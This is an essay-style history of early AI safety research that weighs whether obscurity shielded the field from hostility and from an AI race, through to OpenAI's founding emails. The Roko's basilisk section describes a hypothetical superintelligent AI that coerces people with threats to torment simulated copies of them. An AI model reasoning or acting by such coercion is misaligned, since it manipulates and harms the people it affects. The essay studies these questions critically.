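# Did obscurity protect early AI safety work, and what did attention cost?

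## What obscurity could protect a research field from

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm from losing control of it. Much of the early work dealt with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For roughly fifteen years after 2000, the field had only a few dozen people, and governments, companies and violent extremists mostly ignored them.

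That neglect is over. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from the spring of 2026, mentions a pro-industry network of political committees that had reported raising more than $75 million, and an attack in which someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Some people in the field had long thought that neglect protected it, and feared that publicity would start a race to build dangerous machines. Others thought the neglect wasted years in which the world could have prepared. Both views depend on claims about what obscurity caused, so we need to specify the effects it could have had.

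### The early field and two jumps in salience

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It first set out to build a friendly, self-improving AI, and only later turned to reducing the danger of an unfriendly one. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied existential risks of all kinds. LessWrong is a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. The community around it, known as the rationalist community, published much of the early writing on AI safety there. Money came at first from a few rich individuals, including the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Later it came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning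 to do the most good. EA's main funder in this area was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

The main dates, most of them from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and his co-founders start the Singularity Institute. |
| 2005 | FHI opens at Oxford. |
| 2006 | The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky writes the posts that seed LessWrong. |
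| 2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition program, sets off the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. |
| 2014 | First jump in salience: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warn of AI in public. |
| 2015 | OpenAI begins work, with backing from Musk and Altman. |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority. |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November. |
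| 2023 | Second jump in salience: open letters call for a pause, and 28 countries sign a declaration at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. |
| 2024 | Oxford closes FHI. |

Salience here means how much attention a subject gets from the public, the press, companies and governments, and news coverage is a rough measure of it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on earlier studies to date the first steep rise in AI reporting to about 2014 to 2016. It examines the second rise using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger.

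Those figures measure interest in AI as a whole, and the safety field's own subject drew far less. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) went through every New York Times article published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all. They found 231 mentions of people losing control of AI, or fewer than eight a year. That count is generous because it includes any paragraph that even one of three paid readers marked. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed after nineteen years, it noted in its farewell that topics once confined to the margins of a single philosophy department now occupied leading AI labs and government agencies.

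### How the protection would work

People will act against a research field or misuse its ideas only if they know the field exists, think its subject matters, and see something to gain. Obscurity can keep them from learning about the field. Even if they do learn about it, they may dismiss a topic that only a handful of eccentrics discuss. But obscurity doesn't reduce what they could gain. If advanced AI really would give power to whoever builds it first, that is true whether or not anyone has noticed, and people can discover it even if the field's researchers keep quiet.

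Obscurity could protect against two separate harms. The first is hostile attention to the field, which leads to legal pressure, smear campaigns, spying, threats or violence. The second is racing, which harms everyone because rivals rush development or take less care when each fears that another will get there first. The written arguments for keeping quiet are mostly about racing. Transformer describes a community that worked out of sight so as not to "inadvertently spark an ill-fated race" toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

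An early version of the argument appeared on the forum LessWrong in the spring of 2017. *AGI and mainstream culture* argued that anyone who wanted to avoid an AI arms race should keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, out of the mainstream. The writer reasoned that nobody would hurry to build AGI while the public associated it with the Terminator films and found it "laughable", but that a race would come sooner once AGI looked like a contest whose winner could take over the world. The writer was unsure of this, since mainstream status would also bring talent and government money. One reader replied that publicity would do more for research than for any race, and that nobody knew whether well-informed governments would compete or cooperate. Another thought the discussion a fantasy because LessWrong had no power to change public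 opinion. If so, AGI did not stay out of the mainstream because forum members kept quiet about it.

A state could hope to gain influence from advanced AI. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, used the term "strategic risks" for the harm that could come from how powerful actors respond to the prospect of advanced AI. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, he wrote that anyone who expects AI to decide who has influence in the future will see an opportunity to have more of it. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* likewise objects that the spectre of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations and encourages investment.

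Governments can also respond to attention with bad laws. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 explanation of why Open Philanthropy would take up the cause, Holden Karnofsky feared that raising its profile would add to inaccurate press coverage and then lead to premature regulation. He thought the distorted coverage had already begun. For years afterwards, few legislators knew enough about the issue to overreact to it. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 current members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

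A company gains from opposing a research field when the field threatens to cost it money, most obviously through a law. The early institutes wrote papers rather than legislation, so even a firm that had read them all would have had little reason to fight them. Karnofsky saw a milder danger, that AI researchers might dislike the idea of regulation enough to turn against any discussion of risk. Some did scoff. But *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), a safety researcher's recollection of the period, describes many stranger conversations at conferences around 2016. When asked about work, the researcher would say the aim was to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and the other person would say "That's cool" and describe a computer vision project. These people had heard of the field but did not think it mattered, which was enough to keep them from opposing it.

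An extremist might want to use AI as a weapon, or might want to hurt the people who make it. The AI of 2005 was useless as a weapon, however well known it was. But wanting to hurt AI developers usually depends on a belief about what they are doing, and people in the safety field were saying that the developers' work could kill everyone. Obscurity is most likely to have made a difference here, because nobody can act on a claim they haven't heard. Still, a person can come to hate AI companies for other reasons, such as losing a job.

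### Information hazards and an al-Qaeda memo

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced terms that people later used to describe the risks of publicity. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, as when a capable physicist learns that fission can power a bomb. An attention hazard is the risk of harm from drawing people's attention to a dangerous idea, even one that is already public.

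A person who wants to do great damage has countless possible methods and has to find out which are worth the effort. Defenders who debate their worst weaknesses in public do that sorting for him, and the better they do it, the more they help him. Bostrom also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which information endangers the people who hold it. His example is two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife. A court later sentenced them to death in a trial supposedly about something else.

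But Bostrom also describes how secrecy and neglect can do harm. Clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Important work also goes undone when a subject attracts crackpots, because able academics stay away to protect their reputations. Bostrom acknowledges that studying existential risk could do more harm than good, but hopes it does not. He concludes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

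An al-Qaeda message shows an attention hazard. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna of the Combating Terrorism Center, quotes a message from the files that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote to Atif on 15 April 1999 about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite the weapons' danger, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easily they could be made from readily available materials. The "enemy" may have been William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who in November 1997 held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of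 anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city.

The memo is good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no audience to impress. The warnings seem to have narrowed al-Qaeda's search, much as Bostrom's account would predict, but the memo does not show that they created the desire. Al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

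They did not make the group competent, either. The programme began in May 1999 on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist never obtained a strain of anthrax that causes disease, al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the invasion came. The comparison with AI is loose in any case. The warnings al-Zawahiri described stressed how easily people could make a weapon. People learn from warnings about AI that it is powerful, and the states and companies best able to act on that have many other ways to find out.

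### The rival explanation

Those other ways are central to the main alternative to the protection claim. Perhaps obscurity protected nobody, because there was little yet to protect anyone from. The AI of the 2000s was weak and worth little. As it became powerful and valuable, it drew journalists, investors, ministers and spies, so attention and danger rose together from a common cause.

The timing fits fairly well. In Fast and Horvitz's New York Times data, the share of articles that discuss AI starts to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before the public warnings of 2014. They call the cause unclear but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and are the basis of deep learning. It also followed a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where computer scientists debated limits on research that might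 lead to a loss of human control. So a warning was part of even this early rise.

The second jump in coverage is easier to interpret. ChatGPT, a commercial product, appeared months before the open letters of 2023, and no warning of comparable size came near the start of the surge. Ryazanov and colleagues are careful, however, not to claim that ChatGPT caused the change. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a contributor from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, recalls predicting in 2022 that interest would surge, because Google would see AI models as a threat to its search business once they scored high enough on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge. The contributor was writing after the event, but also reports having given up much technical work that year to prepare material for outsiders. *Diary of a Doomer* likewise attributes the great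 change after 2016 to technology rather than to a shift in the research community's culture.

A weakness of this explanation is that the warnings may have helped make AI powerful. According to Transformer, *Superintelligence* was part of the motive for founding OpenAI. If so, a book of warnings helped lead to ChatGPT, and we can't distinguish between the two accounts from dates alone.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about particular cases. If obscurity really protected the field, hostile attention should follow the warnings and fall mainly on the people who gave them, while quieter groups stay out of trouble. If the common cause, AI's growing power and value, explains most of the trouble, then trouble should follow the money and the machines, and reach builders who never warned anybody. Three questions therefore apply to every case, from the founding of OpenAI to the official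 inquiries of 2026: whether the warnings or AI's growing power and value drew the attention, who was harmed, and whether staying quiet would have prevented the harm.

The hardest question is whether staying quiet would have helped, because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without a given event, such as a book or a letter. The usable evidence is indirect, such as the motives people stated at the time, the order of events, and what happened to comparable people who avoided attention. Staying quiet may also have done harm where it failed to help. Transformer argues that the safety community left a vacuum by operating behind the scenes, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have been filling it.

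## The field before 2014: who noticed it and who did not

The years before 2014 are the closest we have to a test of how obscurity affected AI safety work, but the test is flawed because AI was weak as well as little discussed. The field also had not chosen to be ignored. Its main institute spent much of its first decade looking for an audience and mostly failed to find one among the people it most wanted to reach.

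### A small institute looking for an audience

The Singularity Institute started with very little money. *SIAI* (2011), a study of the institute's tax filings by a LessWrong reader who was thinking of donating, found a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Larger sums began to arrive the next winter, when Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's gifts. In 2007 three men gave a total of $323,000: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). An earlier draft of the same study, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), warned that the institute would have to cut its work if it lost any major donor.

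The filings for later years are in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in a database of American nonprofits:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

About a fifth of MIRI's revenue in 2012 and 2013 came from selling assets, so donors gave roughly $1.0 million in 2012 and $1.3 million in 2013. In 2021 the institute took in $25.6 million, and its *Transparency and Financials* lists several cryptocurrency investors among its largest donors.

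Early in 2011 Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the staff on behalf of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They listed four full-time employees, on salaries from $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. Three more people received room, board and $1,500 a month. The operation cost about $500,000 a year, and Thiel had supplied $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 raised the previous year. By one account from the time, FHI in Oxford got almost all its money from one rich man, James Martin.

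The institute's output was small and odd by academic standards. It began work on a programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote long essays on how to make an AI friendly, then a series of blog posts on clear thinking, the Sequences, which he finished in 2009. That year, staff and fellows presented four papers at two conferences on computing and philosophy. One, by Carl Shulman, was about arms control and runaway AI progress, so the institute was publicly discussing races between states.

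All of this was public. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and the founders of DeepMind met Thiel, their future investor, through it. Popular Science, Popular Mechanics, the Guardian and TIME ran articles, and *SIAI* estimates that the recordings reached hundreds of thousands of viewers. The institute also made an introductory video in 2007 and hired a media director in 2009. Other people were giving similar warnings to larger audiences. Timelines Wiki lists an April 2000 Wired essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a 2004 book on catastrophes by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who seems to have reached his view of AI independently of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

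### Indifference and ridicule

Most AI researchers had given AI safety no thought. A student who joined the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013 expected the experts either to have good reasons not to worry about human extinction, to be looking forward to it, or never to have considered it. Mostly, they had never considered it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI surpassed people, the student answered that it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone at the table reacted as if this were crazy. They also seemed surprised that anyone had a view.

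According to the institute's staff, Tallinn spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none, and became a donor. Karnofsky was less impressed by the lack of rebuttals, and told the staff that there might be none because the people best placed to produce them were "more or less ignoring you".

Those who did respond in public were often amused. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, a teasing reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He allowed that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but argued that they still had to attend to "mundane matters" such as war, disease and helping Democrats win elections. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky the same year, and it went badly. He introduced a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky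 on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by calling Yudkowsky's beliefs "preposterous" and comparing them to a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus. Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) includes a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" and a website called Overpowering Falsehood.

Early AI safety work received a few signs of respect. In December 2009, the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook cited Yudkowsky and mentioned friendly AI. But a student could read that textbook, as thousands did, and go into the field without meeting anyone who worked on the problem.

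### The argument over publicity

The oldest arguments for keeping quiet were about protecting AI development from interference, not about preventing a race. Around 2000, Yudkowsky still wanted to build advanced AI himself, by 2010 at the latest, because he thought that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise destroy humanity first. He worried that publicity would make the public panic and lead the government to stop him.

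Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, wrote that the easiest and safest route required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, no faddish television programmes, and technophobes who were "worrying about something else". He thought this probably wasn't possible, since it relied on nobody outside a technophile minority hearing of the plan and believing it. If his own side did not spread the idea, he thought, someone else would. He still dropped a scheme to run the final program on computers across the internet, because it would have given regulators and protesters a tempting target, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient.

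Yudkowsky saw early that staying quiet also had a drawback, writing in an October 1999 email, *Re: The next 100 months*, that "if you're too quiet, you don't get the resources". He leaned towards recruiting technophiles openly, because technophobes could panic anyway and would accuse him of plotting the end of the world whether or not he admitted it. *Memetics*, a list of ten rules he posted in January 2000, advised supporters to give an audience a shock it would feel, but not one so strong that the audience "runs screaming into the night".

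Ten years later the institute had come to fear unfriendly AI. It wanted people to know about the danger but withheld technical ideas that might help someone build AGI. While Salamon and Shulman were trying to place the institute's arguments in academic journals, their colleagues told Karnofsky that it had no patents or products to show because knowledge useful for building AGI in general could work directly against its mission. Karnofsky thought this was a mistake. He argued that people with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation, and that the profit and prestige would outweigh the risk. In hindsight translation was a poor example, because Google researchers working on it in 2017 developed the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT runs.

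Forum members argued about publicity in more general terms. *Self-improving AGI* raised concerns about what would happen once the public realised that the community was not "some kind of technophile crackpot religion" and that its predictions might come true. It argued that apathy was better than antagonism and that the community should keep the element of surprise over potential enemies. *MIRI strategy* argued for publicity, on the grounds that such a small organisation would find it hard to build the first AGI but could realistically persuade many people that unfriendly AI was a serious concern. Wider concern would almost certainly bring in more money, it added, and it called for a plain pamphlet or video to be the institute's top priority.

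A third complaint was that the institute already had bad publicity. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argued that some of Yudkowsky's remarks put people off the whole subject of existential risk. Shulman accepted that the institute had done some such harm but judged its overall effect positive. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, apparently thought that anyone put off so easily was too irrational to be useful, though the writer was not sure of having understood him.

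Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, took questions from the public on Reddit in 2012 and published a popular introduction, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, in February 2013. Two months later he announced that MIRI, which had already sold the Summit, would put less effort into outreach and more into mathematics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* presents this as a change of research focus and mentions no fear of rivals or enemies. The change did not hurt fundraising. Contributions rose by about a third in 2013 according to the tax filings. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) put the growth at about 75%, but warned that the organisation had changed too much for a fair comparison.

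### What neglect cost

Lack of money, the obvious drawback of obscurity, is easy to overstate. The staff told Karnofsky that a serious project to build a friendly AI might need several million dollars a year, many times what they had. But they said they had no immediate plans for more funding, because they were still laying the groundwork and had not found the team.

The shortage of recruits probably mattered more. In 2003 Yudkowsky was looking for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. That project grew into the Sequences, and the institute came to regard LessWrong as a key place to find staff. In 2010 he also began a Harry Potter fan fiction, which introduced several of the larger donors to the institute. This was an ingenious way to recruit, but a field with ordinary academic standing could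 have advertised for students.

The institute's reputation depended on its work as well as on how many people had heard of it, so more publicity alone might not have given it that standing. Karnofsky already knew the arguments and accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He still declined to recommend the institute, because he saw few impressive achievements and doubted that it had the right people. Publicity would not have changed his mind, and the secrecy about technical ideas made it harder for the staff to change it.

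### Roko's basilisk

The best-known episode of the period began with an attempt to suppress an idea. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a benevolent superintelligent AI that people eventually build. Every day of delay would cost lives the AI could have saved, so it would prefer to have existed sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known it was possible and had not done all they could to bring it about, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. The AI would not yet exist when those people made their choices, but if they foresaw the punishment, fear of it might make them give more. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so by this reasoning, reading the post was enough to put someone at risk.

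A simple objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it exist any earlier, so the punishment makes sense only if the AI has bound itself to carry out such threats. It would have a reason to do that only if the threats worked, and they don't work on people who refuse to respond to them. A reader made much the same point in the comments on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a LessWrong post from December 2010 that reopened the argument.

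Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the forum for about five years. He later explained that he had not thought the argument sound, but was angry that someone who believed an idea harmed its readers would publish it. Forum members called the idea a basilisk, after the images in David Langford's science fiction that kill anyone who looks at them.

In the December comments, some readers were grateful for the deletion, including one who had never seen the post and did not want to. Others found the idea silly and the ban ridiculous. One reader had not taken the post seriously when it appeared, and became badly distressed only after learning of the ban, which suggested that other people believed in the danger. This reaction to the ban is close to the pattern Bostrom described with *Spycatcher*, though the reader blamed much of the distress on depression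 and isolation.

The story then spread beyond the forum. Slate ran an article about it in 2014, and in 2018 newspapers reported that Musk and the musician Grimes had met through a joke about it. A former research associate of the institute later said that only a few people would remember the post if Yudkowsky hadn't reacted as he did. Another forum member replied that moderators delete things all the time and that Roko was at fault for publishing it. Both may be right. The notoriety came from a botched attempt at secrecy, not from the power of AI or any public warning about it. It hurt the field's reputation because for years it was the one thing many outsiders knew about LessWrong.

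### A threat to tell conservatives

Deletions also provoked a threat against the institute, the only one from these years recorded in detail on its own forum. A LessWrong contributor later recalled that someone had tried to blackmail the institute over its moderation, and had persuaded Glenn Beck, a right-wing American broadcaster, that AGI was dangerous, in order to discredit the idea by association. The blackmail claim is roughly true.

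On 10 December 2010, a LessWrong user called waitingforgodel posted *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, which explained how the user was carrying out a vow made seven weeks earlier to answer every deletion on the site by raising existential risk by 0.0001%. Yudkowsky had since deleted a post, and the user claimed to have retaliated twenty minutes later. The method was to email, and perhaps phone, American conservatives in support of an unnamed law that would supposedly make unfriendly AI more likely to arrive before friendly AI. The user wanted the deletions to stop, asked for no money, and denied that this was blackmail, comparing it to a fine for not wearing a seat belt. Readers disagreed. They multiplied the stated risk by the world's population, accused the user of killing an expected 6,790 people over a blog post, and voted the post down to minus 75.

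The evidence does not support the part about Beck. He had interviewed Kurzweil as early as May 2008, more than two years before the threat, according to Press and Appearances' *the Glenn Beck show* (2025). *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* quotes the final chapter of his 2012 book *Cowards*, on the "intelligence explosion". The chapter was friendly, and in it he complained that humanity spends more on lipstick research than on the problems the Singularity Institute and FHI were working on. Nothing in the posts connects the emails to him, and there is no sign that any legislator took up the law.

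The user's threat to tell outsiders about a subject they had not noticed makes sense only because the field was obscure. But the user was a regular on the forum, and keeping quiet towards the outside world does not protect a field from an insider with a grievance.

### How much a quiet decade can prove

No state or corporate action against the institute is documented for these years. Timelines Wiki follows its history almost month by month and lists no lawsuit, official investigation, company campaign, spying or violence against it. Its recorded dealings with the authorities are a tax exemption, which it had by April 2001, and a criminal case over the theft of $118,803 in 2009 by people who had worked for it. An intern uncovered the theft, which was the costliest recorded harm to the institute and had nothing to do with AI. The record would not show any spying that went undetected.

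A lack of attacks proves little about whether obscurity kept the field safe. Suppose, using round numbers chosen only for illustration, that the field had fifty people for ten years, or 500 person-years, and that nobody attacked any of them. If each person's chance of being attacked in a given year is *r*, the chance of seeing no attacks is (1 − *r*)^500, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.006. So at the 95% confidence level, a decade without attacks is compatible with a true yearly risk of up to about 3 in 500 per person.

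That is a high rate, equivalent to about thirty attacks a year in a field of 5,000 people. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, the chance of no attacks in the decade would be 0.999^500, or about 61%, so a field with no protection would more likely than not have had none. Even if obscurity had made attacks impossible, a decade without one would be only about 1.6 times as likely as it would be at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take sixty years without an attack on the same fifty people.

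Lawsuits and official inquiries usually target organisations, and the sample of those is even smaller. Three institutes over ten years make thirty institute-years, and having no lawsuits or inquiries in that time can't rule out a yearly risk of nearly one in ten for each institute. The calculation also treats every year and every person as independent. Real attacks cluster after a scandal or an example to copy, so a quiet period is even less informative than the calculation implies.

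A longer period without attacks also wouldn't show why there were none. Violent opponents of technology were active in those years (in 2011 a parcel bomb from a Mexican group injured two professors at a technical university), but they left AI safety researchers alone. They may never have heard of the researchers. But the researchers had also built nothing that anyone feared, and the institute's budget was smaller than a small software company's payroll.

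## Superintelligence, OpenAI and the claim that warnings started a race

In 2013 the writer Ben Landau-Taylor asked the head of MIRI and another leading rationalist why they expected their campaign about AI risk to help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. He recalls that both already knew the objection and found it entirely plausible, and that neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay for Palladium magazine, he argues that the people who feared superintelligent AI did inspire the companies now building it, by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. He concedes that the old argument was wrong to picture a contest between states rather than between American companies.

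The philosopher Émile Torres goes further in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, finding it plausible that there would be no race to AGI without these people. Torres's best evidence is a 2023 tweet in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Salon lightly edited the wording, and Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling a critic. Altman also had a motive to share the blame. But he was there, and his claims about DeepMind and OpenAI are specific enough to check.

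### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind, the London company that became Google's main AI laboratory, is the earliest case. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the company in the magazine 1843. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010 about building AGI, but his real aim was to get a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference.

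Shane Legg, another co-founder, had written on Yudkowsky's mailing list years earlier. He introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and opened with a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which got him a proper meeting the next day. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the first £2 million, or about $2.25 million according to Business Insider, citing the New York Times. Tallinn, whom critics often name as a founding investor too, explained in a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

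So Altman was right about the funding, but it is less clear that a warning had anything to do with it. Hassabis had planned his career around AI since he was about 20, and in 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, the moment when AI begins to improve itself rapidly, taking too long to arrive. The institute gave an investor and a founder who both wanted AGI a place to meet. The Summit drew people who already believed in the Singularity, so avoiding newspaper coverage would not have kept the two men apart.

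### Musk, Page and Bostrom's book

Musk heard about the danger of AI from Hassabis, who was building it. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, describes Hassabis's visit to Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines could become superintelligent.

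Musk invested in DeepMind and bragged about it to Google co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. That detail also comes from Mallaby's history, as reported in *Book review*, a longer discussion of it on LessWrong. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made an unsuccessful offer, and Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014.

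All of this happened before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. He argues in the book that a superintelligence could take control of the future, that its goals would probably not match ours unless its makers first solved a very hard technical problem, and that they might get only one attempt. The book posed an attention hazard because it could make readers want that power or want to keep someone else from getting it.

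Musk recommended the book on Twitter within weeks and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of the company's early correspondence, says that Musk and Altman both read the book and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Bostrom probably influenced them, but it is unclear how much, since Musk was already alarmed.

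In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at Google, signed the institute's open letter on AI safety, and Musk gave it $10 million for research grants. Landau-Taylor calls the conference the more immediate inspiration for OpenAI, because both men helped found the company by the end of the year. But the grants paid for AI safety research, and the two men's attendance is weak evidence that the conference led to OpenAI.

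Musk's own account centres on a quarrel with Larry Page. He testified in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page thought this would be fine so long as the AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk told the court that this insult was why OpenAI exists, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Emails written at the time are better evidence, because Musk was suing his former partners when he testified and it suited him to appear as the one who cared about humanity.

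### The founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he said, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A month later he suggested a group of seven to ten people to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

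The argument depends on two beliefs. Altman and Musk had to think that AGI was possible and enormously important, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been saying for years and most AI researchers had not. They also had to think that Google was likely to build it first and could not be trusted with it. That second belief came from Google's purchase of DeepMind and from what Musk knew of Page, not from the safety field's warnings.

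The correspondence repeatedly shows fear of Google. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists a November 2015 email in which Musk proposed the name "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the same email, he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". When Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an announcement that mentioned $100 million, Musk wanted $1 billion, because the smaller sum would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On 11 December, the day OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the whole team, and he proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

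Musk and Altman were now acting as if they were in a race, and they knew the objections to it. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the published correspondence sent Musk a blog post arguing that giving away AI research could increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." That April he told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the aim was safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

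OpenAI's founding also ended Hassabis's hope of gathering the best AI scientists in a single careful project. Musk and Reid Hoffman, an investor, had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, and Hassabis felt double-crossed when they then backed a competitor.

By 2017 the partners were afraid of each other as well. They agreed that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted control of the company that would replace it. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" by Hassabis, so it made no sense to create a structure that could let Musk become a dictator. Musk stopped funding OpenAI, told his partners in January 2018 that it was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and left that year.

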